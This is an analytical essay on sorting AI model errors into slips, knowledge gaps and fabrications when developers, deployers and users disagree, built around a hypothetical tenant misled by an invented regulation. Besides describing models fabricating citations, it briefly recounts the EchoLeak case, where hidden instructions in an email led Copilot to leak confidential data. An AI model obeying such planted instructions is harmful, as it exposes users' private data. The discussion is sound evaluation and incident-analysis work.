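# Classifying AI model errors when developers and users disagree about the kind of failure

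## What developers and users disagree about when a model gets something wrong

Error classification means sorting an AI model's wrong outputs into kinds, such as a slip on something the model otherwise gets right, a gap in its knowledge, an invented source, or a misread request. Engineers use it to decide what to fix, and courts, insurers and complaints departments use it to decide who pays. The developer builds the model, the deployer offers it in a product or service, and the user relies on its output. These three parties often classify the same output as different kinds of failure.

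In a hypothetical case, a tenant learns of a rent increase and asks a legal-information assistant how much notice the law requires. The assistant answers 30 days and cites a regulation that does not exist. The correct answer is 60 days. The tenant pays the higher rent a month too early, discovers the error, and complains. The developer calls the failure a knowledge gap because the model evidently never learned the tenancy rules. The tenant calls it a fabrication, and the deployer says the tenant should have checked the answer.

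Each label implies a different repair. If the model lacks the rule, the developer can add it to the training data or to a store of documents that the assistant searches before answering. That would not prevent fabricated citations, because an assistant that has learned the 60-day rule can still make up a regulation about deposits. If the problem is the fabrication, the repair is to check every citation against a register of real regulations, or to train the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information. If the tenant was at fault, the model needs no repair, and the deployer adds a warning to the page.

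The choice of label also affects who is blamed and who pays. "Knowledge gap" is mild, because no product covers everything, and compensation then seems to depend on whether anyone promised that this one covered tenancy law. "Fabrication" sounds like forgery and strengthens the tenant's claim to the overpaid month. "Should have checked" leaves some or all of the loss with the tenant. Each party has picked the label that costs it least, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

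Some evidence suggests that the label matters to users too. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people scripted chats in which a chatbot made a mistake and a user caught it. In one chat the bot cited an article that did not exist; in another it gave a reservation time that seemed wrong because of a time zone. Participants were less willing to trust the bot's next answer after the nonexistent article than after the wrong time, but their anger and readiness to give up on the bot did not differ significantly. About 12 percent of comments on the wrong time blamed the user's own input or behaviour, compared with 4 percent for the nonexistent article. Some of these differences may come from the particular stories, since the study used only one per kind of error and a time-zone mix-up is unusually easy to blame on the user. Among participants who rejected an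 apology that explained the cause, about 12 percent complained of excuses or shifted blame. A user who is told that an error was a "knowledge gap" may well hear that as an excuse too.

Users sometimes explain fabrications as gaps, though, much as developers do. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, put open questions to 63 computer-engineering students. Nearly a quarter of the students' comments about what goes wrong concerned incorrect or nonexistent sources, and other invented information was the next most common topic. When asked why this happens, many students gave an explanation close to the developer's, saying that the model makes things up when it cannot find the answer in its "database". This is a misconception, because a language model generates text and does not look up entries. Others blamed users for writing bad prompts. These views are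 compatible, so a single student could hold all of them.

### Three questions under one label

That is possible because the labels answer different questions.

The output gives the wrong number of days and cites a regulation that does not exist. Anyone with access to the law can confirm both errors. "Fabrication" describes what the output got wrong.

"Knowledge gap" is a claim about the cause of the error, and the sentence on the tenant's screen cannot establish that cause. The training data may never have contained the rule, the model may have learned the rule but failed to produce it this time, or a search step may have retrieved the law of a neighbouring state.

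Who is responsible for the error depends on what people promised, what they warned of, what they could foresee and what the law requires of them. "The tenant should have checked" is a claim about responsibility. So all three parties could be right at once.

The trouble starts when someone assumes that the cause of an error settles who is to blame, as in "the model didn't know, so nobody is to blame". Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheet errors, argues in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) that no single error scheme is best, because designers need categories that call for different repairs, while the legal system needs categories that help assign responsibility. In *Thinking is Bad* (2008), he treats most errors as blameless but considers it culpable to build a spreadsheet without enough expertise for the job. By that reasoning, a knowledge gap can be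 more blameworthy than a slip. For example, a company that sells legal answers from a model nobody tested on tenancy law looks more blameworthy than one whose well-tested model occasionally slips.

The deployer's argument also assumes that because the tenant could have checked the answer, the tenant had reason to. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) separates visible failures, which the user notices and reacts to, from invisible ones, where the user goes away satisfied with a wrong answer. The failure in the tenant's case was invisible on the day. Even among the engineering students near the end of a degree in Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey, only 46 percent of the comments about spotting hallucinations described any kind of verification. Many of the other comments described relying on answers looking illogical or unexpected, and "30 days" looks like neither. The citation made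 the answer easy to check, but it also made checking seem unnecessary.

Published schemes for classifying AI errors often mix description with cause. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which draws its categories from 18 months of Reddit posts, puts hallucinations, fabrications and inaccuracies in one class with arithmetic errors and ignored instructions, and defines some of the entries by their supposed trigger. That may be good enough for counting complaints, but it would settle nothing for the tenant, because the wrong number and the invented regulation fall into the same class. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) gives each wrong answer to a mathematics problem one label, and has a single category for a model that "lacks/misuses" a required fact or formula, although the developer would need to tell lacking from misusing. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) sorts errors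 by the skill that the model failed to show, and its "Factual Error" likewise covers both failing to retrieve accurate information and failing to generate it. But it does include a "Hard to Analyze" class for errors whose nature a reviewer cannot determine with confidence.

### Slips, mistakes and violations in people

The study of human error is the obvious place to look for better categories. The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason and the engineer Jens Rasmussen developed its standard vocabulary. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason builds on this idea by asking in turn whether the person intended to act, whether the action went as planned, and whether the plan reached its goal. An action that did not go as planned is a slip or a lapse, while one that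 went as planned but did not reach its goal is a mistake.

Rasmussen supplied the division of mistakes. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Rasmussen distinguished skilled action that runs without conscious attention, action that follows a stored rule, and action in unfamiliar situations, where no rule is available and the person has to reason from general knowledge. Reason then built his own model on these levels, as the engineering blog Surfing Complexity recounts in *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026). The resulting kinds are easy to recognise in daily life:

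- A slip is a right intention wrongly carried out. Norman's example is setting off for the fish store, following the habitual route and arriving home with no fish.
- A lapse is a failure of memory. You come home and find the letter you meant to post still on the hall table.
- A rule-based mistake applies a familiar rule where it does not fit, or applies a bad one. A cook who has halved the ingredients of a cake halves the baking time as well.
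- A knowledge-based mistake comes from working something out without a rule to go by. A visitor lost in a strange city reasons that the river must lead back to the station, and it doesn't.
- A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, such as speeding.

Much of this is attractive for AI because the categories suggest different remedies and separate ordinary errors from misconduct. But applying them requires finding out what the person meant to do, since violations depend on whether the person acted deliberately and the other categories depend on how an intention relates to what followed.

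Researchers on human error try to record what the person was thinking. Norman wanted this written down immediately after each slip, along with how the slip came to light, though some of the collections he borrowed fell short of this. In *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?* an experienced nurse recounts giving a patient co-codamol instead of codeine. She had seen "codeine", but she was busy and remembered that the patient had always been on co-codamol. Her account shows that this was a slip. If she had given the same wrong drug because she believed the two were interchangeable, it would have been a mistake. Even with such evidence, *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* found that some errors fitted more than one of Reason's categories.

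A reviewer of the tenant's transcript has no account like the nurse's to work from. In Norman's terms, "30 days" was a slip if the assistant was going to write 60, and a mistake if it was going to write 30 all along. The transcript is the same either way, and it is not clear that either description fits anything inside the model.

If asked why it answered as it did, the assistant would give a reason, but that reason would be another output that needs checking. People's reports have limits too, and Rasmussen pointed out that skilled performers cannot describe how they control what they do. Norman's driver, however, only needs to know that he wanted fish, not how he controlled the car.

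The kind of record also limits what a reviewer can infer. *Notes on human performance analysis* (Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen, 1981) compares the sources available for studying nuclear plant operators. Routine event reports contain checklists and free-text comments. Interviews after an incident add the operators' own accounts. Research simulators provide more information, because operators can think aloud during the exercise and comment on a replay afterwards. A bare chat transcript is near the least informative end of this range. Some AI agents leave a log of intermediate steps, which is more informative. For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a model processed such logs and generated free-text explanations of why each faulty passage was wrong, with diagnoses such as "premature commitment". These diagnoses are still inferences from text, and the final scheme assigns each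 faulty passage exactly one primary fault.

*A Hierarchical Error Framework for Reliable Automated Coding in Communication Research* (2025) starts from Reason's levels but sorts AI errors into knowledge, reasoning and complexity layers, without claiming that these mirror human cognition. This approach seems right, but a reviewer who uses such layers still needs evidence beyond the wrong answer to decide which one failed.

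The category of violation transfers better than the other categories, but it applies to the people around the model. If a deployer's own rules require a lawyer to test the assistant before launch and a manager skips the test, the manager has committed a violation in the ordinary sense, and investigators can interview them.

### The same problem in finished spreadsheets

Spreadsheet researchers ran into this difficulty long before anyone classified chatbot transcripts. They wanted to know why spreadsheets contain errors, but they usually had only the finished file, with no record of what the builder had intended.

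In *Revisiting*, Panko acknowledges that nearly all the evidence in the field describes how errors look from outside, while nearly all the published schemes explain errors by what went on in the builder's head. He doubts that anyone can tell from a file whether the builder was following a rule or reasoning from general knowledge. In *Thinking is Bad*, he argues that researchers must validate a scheme designed for watching people at work before they apply it to finished spreadsheets.

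Panko and his colleague Halverson sorted 209 errors from an experiment into mechanical errors (typing, pointing at the wrong cell), logic errors (a wrong formula or method) and omissions. They disagreed about only one error, which occurred in three spreadsheets. The builders had added expenses to revenues to get income, when they should have subtracted them. One researcher called it a logic error and the other a mechanical one, and after discussion they settled on mechanical. But a builder who hit the wrong key and a builder who misunderstood income would both leave the same plus sign in the cell, so the spreadsheets could not show whether the agreed classification was right. The tenant's "30" likewise does not show which kind of error produced it.

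The high agreement on everything else suggests that two people with shared conventions can sort most errors by how they look. It is much weaker evidence about causes, and Panko did not always follow his own caution on this point. When he reanalyzed spreadsheets made by 82 people, he split the mechanical errors, 41 percent of the total, into slips (19 percent) and lapses (22 percent). He said the lapses often came from misreading or misremembering cost figures in the instructions, but a wrong figure in a cell could equally be a typing error.

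He advised looking beyond the file, at the requirements and the design. Nuclear-safety researchers had gone further and stopped relying on a single label for each error. Rasmussen, Pedersen and colleagues (1981), in *Classification system for reporting events involving human malfunctions*, proposed separate entries for the outward form of an error, the mental step that failed, the mechanism behind the failure and its cause. Plant staff could record the outward form on a preprinted form. The other three entries required human-factors specialists and, often, interviews. Staff could therefore record what happened with confidence even if the entry for the cause was blank or uncertain.

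### Working definitions

The same separation can be carried over to models, with definitions that a reviewer can apply without knowing what a model intended.

| Term | Working definition |
|---|---|
| Slip | A wrong output on a matter the model gets right when asked in an equivalent way |
| Knowledge gap | A wrong output on a matter the model gets wrong under every equivalent request that was tried |
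| Fabrication | An output that presents as real a source, event, fact or action that does not exist or for which the model had no basis |

"Slip" keeps part of its human meaning when applied to a model. Norman's driver knows the way to the fish store and would get there on another day. Nobody can look up what a model intended, but anyone with access to it can reword the question and see whether it ever answers "60 days". If it does, the tenant's wrong answer was a slip; otherwise the developer's label of "knowledge gap" holds, but only for the requests tried so far.

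These definitions lose some detail. A model that always applies the neighbouring state's rule has a knowledge gap under them, whereas Reason would probably call the error a rule-based mistake.

"Fabrication" here describes how the output relates to the world and to the information the model had, and doesn't imply intent to deceive. It can therefore apply alongside either of the other two terms. The nonexistent regulation is a fabrication whether the wrong number beside it was a slip or a gap. "Hallucination" is too broad for this purpose. Shoufan and Esmaeil, following earlier research, use it for fluent, authoritative-looking content that is incorrect, fabricated or unsupported, which covers both the number and the regulation.

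Later sections test whether these definitions hold, especially whether asking the model again can separate a slip from a gap, and what counts as the model having "no basis" for what it wrote.

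## Establishing what the model did and whether it was an error

### One reply, several failures

The reply the tenant complained about contained two errors, and either could have happened without the other. If the assistant had correctly written "60 days", the tenant would have paid the right rent but still received an invented regulation as the source. Citing the real tenancy act would not have corrected "30 days". A reviewer who must put one label on the whole reply has to leave out one of these errors, and the developer and the tenant will disagree about which.

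So the unit to classify is the single claim, or the single action if the assistant can do things such as send letters. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on Chinese legal questions, lists 27 classes of error. They include "source fabrication", for a statute or case that does not exist, and "period error", for a wrong deadline or limit. The tenant's reply would get both labels. The scheme separately records procedural errors, such as a bad search or a misread result, so a single step can contain both a legal error and a procedural one.

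Counting different kinds of failure separately can show what a single label hides. For *HalluHard* (2026), Fan, Delsad and colleagues told models to cite a source for each factual claim, then checked whether the source existed and whether it supported what the model had written. On research questions, GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode failed the existence check on 28 percent of claims and the support check on 74 percent. With web search, the figures fell to 6 and 52 percent. Search removed most of the nonexistent sources but left most of the unsupported claims, which matters to a developer choosing a repair.

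How finely to split a reply is a judgement. A workable rule is to split wherever one part could be true while another is false, and to keep any hedge attached, because "probably 30 days" is a different claim from "30 days". Splitting can go too far. Fan and colleagues judged code as a whole, because a function that looks invented on its own may be defined a few lines earlier. Smaller units also don't guarantee agreement. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical answers, annotators judged whole responses and then their sections. Agreement was low at both levels, even though the annotators didn't have to agree on what counts as one claim.

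### Wrong by which standard

Even when a claim has been cleanly separated, whether it is wrong depends on the standard used to judge it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarization might call this an error because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might call it correct.

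They propose stating three things before judging an output: the reference that settles what is true, the part of it that the model could see, and the rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. They then label each claim true, false or unknown, and count the output as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The "unknown" label is useful because a claim isn't an error just because nobody can check it.

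For the tenant's reply, at least four standards are in play:

- The facts. Here these are the law in force where the tenant lives, on the day of the question. By this standard "30 days" is wrong.
- The supplied documents. If the assistant's search step returned an outdated handbook that gives 30 days, the answer matches its source and is still wrong in law.
- The instruction. If the tenant had asked about a shop lease and the assistant had correctly stated the rule for homes, the reply would be true and would still fail.
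- The product's specification, meaning what the developer and deployer set out to provide. If they meant the assistant to cover one state only, it should have declined questions from elsewhere.

The same sentence can be correct by one of these standards and wrong by another. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that reads a text dating Google's founding to 2001 and answers 1998, which is factually correct but unfaithful to the text. Conversely, in *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a physics evaluation by Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 followed a real document but broke an instruction when it took the starting data for one problem from a relevant published paper, although the prompt specified different data.

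*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. In its experiment, people labeled 900 model answers for factual correctness, and seven AI judges then labeled the same answers. Under one prompt, the judges had to look for anything that a short reference answer did not support, and under another, for contradictions and false specifics. The two rules give different labels when an answer is right and adds a true detail that the reference lacks.

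On the 300 answers from one model, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 under the support prompt and 20 under the correctness prompt. Its agreement with the human labels rose from 0.31 to 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Claude Opus 4.7's agreement rose only from 0.71 to 0.76, so two capable judges had applied the same support prompt very differently. The result means that two reviewers can agree on everything in an answer and still disagree about whether to call it a "hallucination". It doesn't make support the worse standard, because the people had labelled for factual correctness.

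For the tenant, the facts have to come first, because the law determines whether the landlord's notice was valid, whatever a handbook said. The other standards help locate the failure. A reviewer should record a separate verdict for each standard instead of a single verdict of "wrong".

### When the reference answer is wrong

People who write answer keys make mistakes too. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, each with a solution that nobody could look up. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right, though at first it seemed to have missed several more. When the organisers checked with the physicists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and the model's answer proved correct in each of those cases.

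Two other prompts did not specify a convention, so the organisers widened the answer key to accept the conventions the models had chosen. Even the one remaining miss is arguable. The task was to find an equation that would generate a given curve, and the organisers acknowledge that the solution involves some play on the wording of the prompt.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) reports the same problem in six existing physics benchmarks. Physicists sorted apparent failures into model errors, grader errors (the grader rejected a right answer) and benchmark errors (the question or reference solution was defective). In the three benchmarks built from public exercises and exams, only 4 of 152 audited cases were model errors. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is equal.

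That ratio would not hold for wrong answers in general. For these three benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by one strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and faulty keys are especially common among such questions. An audit of rejected answers also misses wrong answers that a faulty key accepts. If the developer's test set still lists a 30-day rule from before a reform, the assistant would have passed its tenancy test and still misled the tenant. The reviewer therefore has to check the 60-day figure as carefully as the 30-day one, against the text of the statute for the right state, date and type of tenancy.

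### "Working as intended"

The product's specification is the easiest standard for a company facing a complaint to interpret in its own favor, because the company writes it. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, examines LexisNexis's promise of "linked hallucination-free legal citations". When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the company's tool named a real case decided by a different judge. The citation linked to a real document, so it kept the promise in the narrowest sense, but the answer was false. The study counts a response as hallucinated if it is incorrect or cites a source that does not support it.

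Software developers have long had the same argument about what counts as a bug. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) measured how often the label is wrong. They reclassified 7,401 resolved reports from five open-source Java projects by the work that resolved them, counting a report as a bug only if developers had to correct the code. By that test, 33.8 percent of the reports filed as bugs were something else, such as requests for new features, improvements or gaps in the documentation. Across all types of report, 42.6 percent had the wrong type. These errors carry over to any data based on the labels, and on average 39 percent of the files marked as defective had never had a bug.

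One researcher classified every report. A second researcher, without seeing the new labels, rechecked the 3,093 that looked misfiled. They disagreed on 340 and settled those together. Nobody rechecked the reports whose original labels the first researcher had kept, so the true share of misfiled reports may be higher.

Herzig and colleagues suspect that the main reason is a difference in viewpoint. Users report whatever doesn't work as they expect, many trackers set the type to "bug" by default, and developers rarely correct the label after solving the problem. In one case, a user of the Tomcat web server reported that it ignored a setting, and the developers corrected the setting's spelling in the documentation. The researchers classed the report as a documentation problem, which was correct under their rules because the code needed no repair. But anyone who copied the misspelt name from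 the manual had a server that did not behave as the manual described.

Their test sorts problems by the repair they need, which is how a developer sees them, and they accept that other rules would give other numbers. The tenant's deployer might similarly say that the assistant offers general guidance and that nobody designed it to state notice periods. That may be true, but it would be a judgment about the specification, and "30 days" would still be wrong in law. The reviewer should also ask for the specification as it stood on the day of the reply, since a scope statement written after the complaint is very weak evidence.

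### What to preserve

Finding out why a claim was wrong requires records that soon disappear. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes into three groups. System factors include the training data, the training methods, the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer or deployer) and the software around the model. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information that reached the agent. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act, though the paper stresses that the term does not assume a human-like mind.

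The groups form a chain in which system and contextual factors lead to the cognitive error closest to the harm. The possible causes of the tenant's wrong number can therefore combine. For example, the search may have returned a neighbouring state's rules, and the model may then have overlooked the state's name at the top of the page.

Each group of factors needs its own evidence. In this scheme, user prompts, outside information and details of the tools are relevant to contextual factors, while system documentation and change logs are relevant to system factors. A few records are relevant to all three groups, including the model's outputs and the written reasoning that some models produce before answering. That reasoning does not always reflect what produced the answer, so it can suggest a cause but not prove it.

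The table applies this to the categories at issue between the tenant, the deployer and the developer.

| Evidence | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|
| Exact wording of the question | Whether the assistant misread the request or the user left out something essential, such as the state |
| System prompt | Whether the assistant broke an instruction or obeyed a bad one, such as "always cite a regulation" |
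| Model version | Slip or knowledge gap, since reviewers have to put the question to the same model again |
| Sampling settings | Slip or knowledge gap, since they control how much chance enters each answer |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the model had any basis for the claim (fabrication), and whether the search fetched the wrong law |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether an action that the assistant reported took place, and whether the tool failed or the model misread its output |
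| Conversation history | Whether the error began in this reply, in an earlier one or with the user |
| Date and place of the request | Which law applied, and so whether there was an error at all |

A model usually picks its words partly at random, and an easily overlooked setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once through each version of their test and warn that another run could give different answers. A single answer of "30 days" is therefore weak evidence that the model never learned the rule.

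Conversation history can change the category of an error. Fan and colleagues found that between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies. If the invented regulation first appeared three replies earlier, the reviewer should look for the cause there. If the tenant had typed its name first, after reading it on a forum, the assistant repeated a falsehood it should have checked, which is a different failure from inventing one.

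### Who holds the evidence

The companies hold most of the items in the table. The developer usually has the model's logs and version history, the deployer has the system prompt and the document store, and the tenant has a screenshot. Unless they have a legal duty to disclose, the companies decide how much of the rest the tenant sees.

Outside experts face the same limit. Ezell and colleagues examine EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. From public information, they could tell what had happened, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests or had distinguished them and complied anyway. Investigators would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning to find out which.

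The imbalance gets worse with time because companies may delete their logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing. The tenant noticed the error only after paying the higher rent, and by then a 30-day log could have been deleted. A user should save the whole conversation with its date and any identifier, and complain early enough for the company to preserve the logs.

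The tenant can establish the fabrication without the developer's help, using a screenshot and a copy of the law. Of the two, only the developer can test the "knowledge gap" label it proposed, and the developer has a stake in the result. A reviewer should treat that label as a hypothesis until the developer produces the records.

Sometimes nobody can test the model any more because the developer has withdrawn it. Ezell and colleagues note that reconstructing an incident may require the same model version and runtime environment. Without them, a reviewer cannot repeat the question and so cannot tell a slip from a knowledge gap. If the successor model answers "60 days", that doesn't show whether the old model knew the rule, because the developer may have added it in between. An updated document store causes the same problem even when the model has not changed.

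Old logs can sometimes provide the missing evidence. If the same version told another tenant in the same state "60 days" that month, with the same documents available, the wrong answer was a slip. A few logged "30 days" answers would be only weak evidence of a knowledge gap, because the model might have answered correctly if the question had been worded differently. The developer may also have kept a copy of a model it no longer sells, in which case it can still run the test.

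The verdicts on the number and the regulation still hold after the model is withdrawn, because they never depended on access to it. If the deployer kept the retrieved documents, a reviewer can also check whether they gave the assistant any basis for its answer. But if neither the model nor adequate logs remain, the reviewer has to record "undetermined" for whether the error was a slip or a knowledge gap, however confident the developer is.

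## Testing whether the model had the knowledge

Anyone who doubts the label "knowledge gap" can ask the developer to put the tenant's question to the model again, as long as the developer can still run the version that answered it. The hard part is deciding what counts as the same question, how often to ask it, and how many right answers are enough. Researchers have decided these differently, and the same set of replies can be classified as a slip or a gap depending on their choices.

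### Asking the same question six times

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) described an early procedure in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They put each question to a small open model six times. In one run the model always chose the most probable next piece of text, and in the other five it chose with a little randomness. They concluded that the model lacked the knowledge if none of the six replies contained the correct answer, and that it had the knowledge if all six did.

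They left out the questions that fell in between, which made up only about 5 percent in their trials. That is workable in research, but a reviewer who has to settle a complaint can't drop the case because the model was right on some attempts but not others.

Simhi and colleagues then took questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts and changed the text that preceded them in the prompt. The mildest change was an instruction to be factual and precise, with a single worked example. Even this led Llama 3.1 8B to change its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The harshest change put three other questions with wrong answers before the question being tested. Between 4 and 24 percent of the answers were now wrong, depending on the model, the question set and the change. Consistently correct answers in one setting therefore don't rule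 out a wrong answer in another.

Adding a sentence that asked for factual answers, whatever the problems in the text, also affected the two groups of errors differently. It corrected 9 to 51 percent of the errors on questions whose answers the model had known, but never more than 3.2 percent of the errors on the other questions. Part of this difference comes from how the questions were grouped, since a model that failed a question six times is unlikely to get it right on a seventh try. Still, rewording the assistant's instructions will probably not fix a real knowledge gap.

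### Stored but not recalled

A model may have learned the right answer even if it never gives it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the band Oasis, which played its first show at the Boardwalk club. A model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played but fail when asked which band first played at the Boardwalk. An ordinary accuracy score would not distinguish this failure from one where the model never learned the fact.

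Their procedure therefore tests both whether a model *encodes* a fact and whether it *knows* it. A model encodes a fact if training has stored it somewhere in the model. They test this by showing the model the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer comes and letting it continue, or by asking a question directly after the passage. A model knows a fact if it can answer plain questions about it without the passage. They use two wordings of the direct question and two of the reverse one.

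The model answers each question eight times, and another model grades the replies. The grade of a question *q* is the share of right answers among the replies that the grader could mark right or wrong:

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

The model encodes the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two passage tasks. It knows the fact only if g(q) > 0.5 for all four plain questions. Reproducing a fact in one context is enough to show that training stored it. The standard for knowledge is stricter because a model that knows a fact should still answer correctly when the wording or direction of the question changes.

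Calderon and colleagues ran the plain questions with and without "thinking", the intermediate text that a model can generate before its answer. They ran the passage tasks only without it, so that a model could not pass by working out the answer. It is an encoding failure if the model neither encodes nor knows a fact, and a recall failure if the model encodes the fact but doesn't know it even with thinking.

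They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 percent of them. Without thinking, these models could not recall 25 to 33 percent, and with thinking they still missed 11 to 12 percent. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model encoded but did not directly know, but at most 20 percent of the facts it did not encode. Since recalling these facts requires no chain of reasoning, the most likely explanation is that thinking helps the model retrieve what training had already stored.

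The figure of 25 to 33 percent needs careful interpretation, because a model that fails any one of the four questions about a fact is counted as failing on that fact. Among the facts it encoded, GPT-5 recalled 83 percent when asked directly and 74 percent when asked in reverse. The direct figure is closer to the tenant's situation, because a tenant would ask how much notice the law requires and is unlikely to ask which state requires 60 days.

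A fact's rarity also affects whether a model recalls it. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 85 percent from the popular pages but only 63 percent from the obscure ones. A model can therefore fail on an obscure rule even if its training covered it.

In the tenant's case, a reviewer could give the model the text of the tenancy act up to the number and see whether it continues with "60 days". The surrounding text adds information, so this is not an equivalent request. A correct continuation would therefore not reclassify the error from a knowledge gap to a slip under the working definitions, but it would be strong evidence against the developer's statement that the model never learned the rule.

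### Asking in other words

Those working definitions match the "re-elicitation test" in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026). A reviewer starts from a request that produced a wrong answer and draws up a finite set of test conditions. Each condition combines a paraphrase of the question, an instruction such as "output only the answer", and a randomness setting. No condition may add a hint.

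Write c₀ for the original request, V for the set of other conditions, and r(c) for the model's reply under condition c. If r(c₀) is wrong, the labels follow from two rules:

- The error is a slip if r(c) is correct for at least one c in V.
- It is a knowledge gap if r(c) is wrong, and expresses no uncertainty, for c₀ and every c in V.

Kim and colleagues call the slip a "semantic illusion" and the gap a "confabulation", a word that other researchers use differently. They use a separate label when the model never answers correctly but expresses uncertainty under at least one condition.

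Applying the ban on hints takes some judgement. "What is the minimum notice for a rent increase here?" is a fair paraphrase of the tenant's question if it names the same state, but "Is it 60 days?" gives the answer away. Naming the tenancy act is borderline, because the name might lead the model to the right rule when the tenant's own words did not. Kim and colleagues checked their paraphrases by measuring whether they made the correct answer more probable. On average, they made almost no difference for either slips or gaps.

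Researchers tested two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on short factual questions, writing 30 paraphrases of each. To see how many paraphrases a reviewer needs, they drew smaller sets from the 30 and compared the resulting labels with those from the full set. With about ten paraphrases, agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.8, and further paraphrases changed fewer labels.

That makes ten a sensible default for research, but it is less reassuring for a single case. The ten paraphrases come from the same pool as the 30, so some of the agreement is automatic, and the labels from all 30 can also be wrong. Even with a kappa of 0.8, some individual errors get the wrong label, and the tenant's only error could be one of them.

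Calderon and colleagues compared formal with natural wordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect on overall success rates. This is compatible with the premise of this section's test, because if one wording helps on some facts and hurts on as many others, individual answers change while the totals stay the same. Kim and colleagues look at individual questions, which is what a reviewer needs.

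### Three right answers out of ten

Suppose a reviewer rephrases the tenant's question ten times, and the model answers "60 days" three times and "30 days" seven times. The table applies each procedure's rule to these ten replies. This simplifies the first two procedures, because Simhi and colleagues ask a question repeatedly in the same words, and Calderon and colleagues collect eight replies to each question.

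| Procedure | Rule | Label for 3 right out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues | All right means the model has the knowledge, none right means it lacks it | No label |
| Calderon and colleagues | More than half right on every plain question means the model knows the fact | Not known; the passage tasks decide whether the model encodes it |
| Kim and colleagues | One right answer is enough for a slip | Slip |

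The model and its replies are the same in every row. The rules differ because they measure different things: whether the model answers consistently, whether it reliably answers correctly, and whether it can produce the right answer at all.

For a dispute about whether the model had the knowledge, the last rule fits best, since even one right answer is some evidence against "it never learned this". But calling the error a "slip" then overstates the model's reliability. When a nurse slips, listeners assume that she normally gives the right drug, whereas this model gives the wrong notice period seven times out of ten. Correct answers were even rarer in Kim and colleagues' experiment. For the median slip, Llama was right on only 13 percent of the paraphrases and Gemma on 17 percent.

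A reviewer should record the count next to the label, as in "slip, 3 of 10". Otherwise a developer could present an assistant that usually misstates the law as one that made a rare mistake.

### How hard one looks

The label also depends on how many rephrasings the reviewer tries. Suppose each rephrasing has an independent 0.05 chance of producing the right answer. The probability that all of them fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, for ten rephrasings and 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21, for thirty. A reviewer who stops at ten will therefore probably record a knowledge gap, while one who tries thirty on the same model will probably record a slip. A reviewer would need 59 rephrasings to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one right answer.

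Ten tries can also miss knowledge in less extreme cases. Llama's median slip had a 13 percent success rate, and at that rate ten independent tries would all fail about a quarter of the time. Real paraphrases are not fully independent, because wordings that share the same key terms may well fail together, so ten near-copies of one sentence are a weaker test than ten varied questions.

More tests can turn a gap into a slip but not the reverse, because a right answer still counts even if the model fails later tests. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their share of gaps as an upper limit on the knowledge a model cannot reach.

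This gives both sides of a dispute something to exploit. A developer who prefers "knowledge gap" can stop early. An opponent who prefers "slip" can go on rephrasing until something works and present only that attempt. Both should agree on the test before anyone runs it, including:

- the exact wordings, preferably written by someone with no stake in the result
- the number of runs for each wording, since a single run mixes the effect of the wording with chance
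- the model version, system prompt, documents and randomness settings
- whether the model may think before answering
- the grading rule, such as whether "two months" counts as "60 days"
- how many right answers make a slip

Simhi and colleagues graded each reply by looking for an exact match within its first few words or word pieces. This method would mark "two months" wrong if the expected answer were "60 days". In tenancy law that grade may be correct, because two months are not always 60 days.

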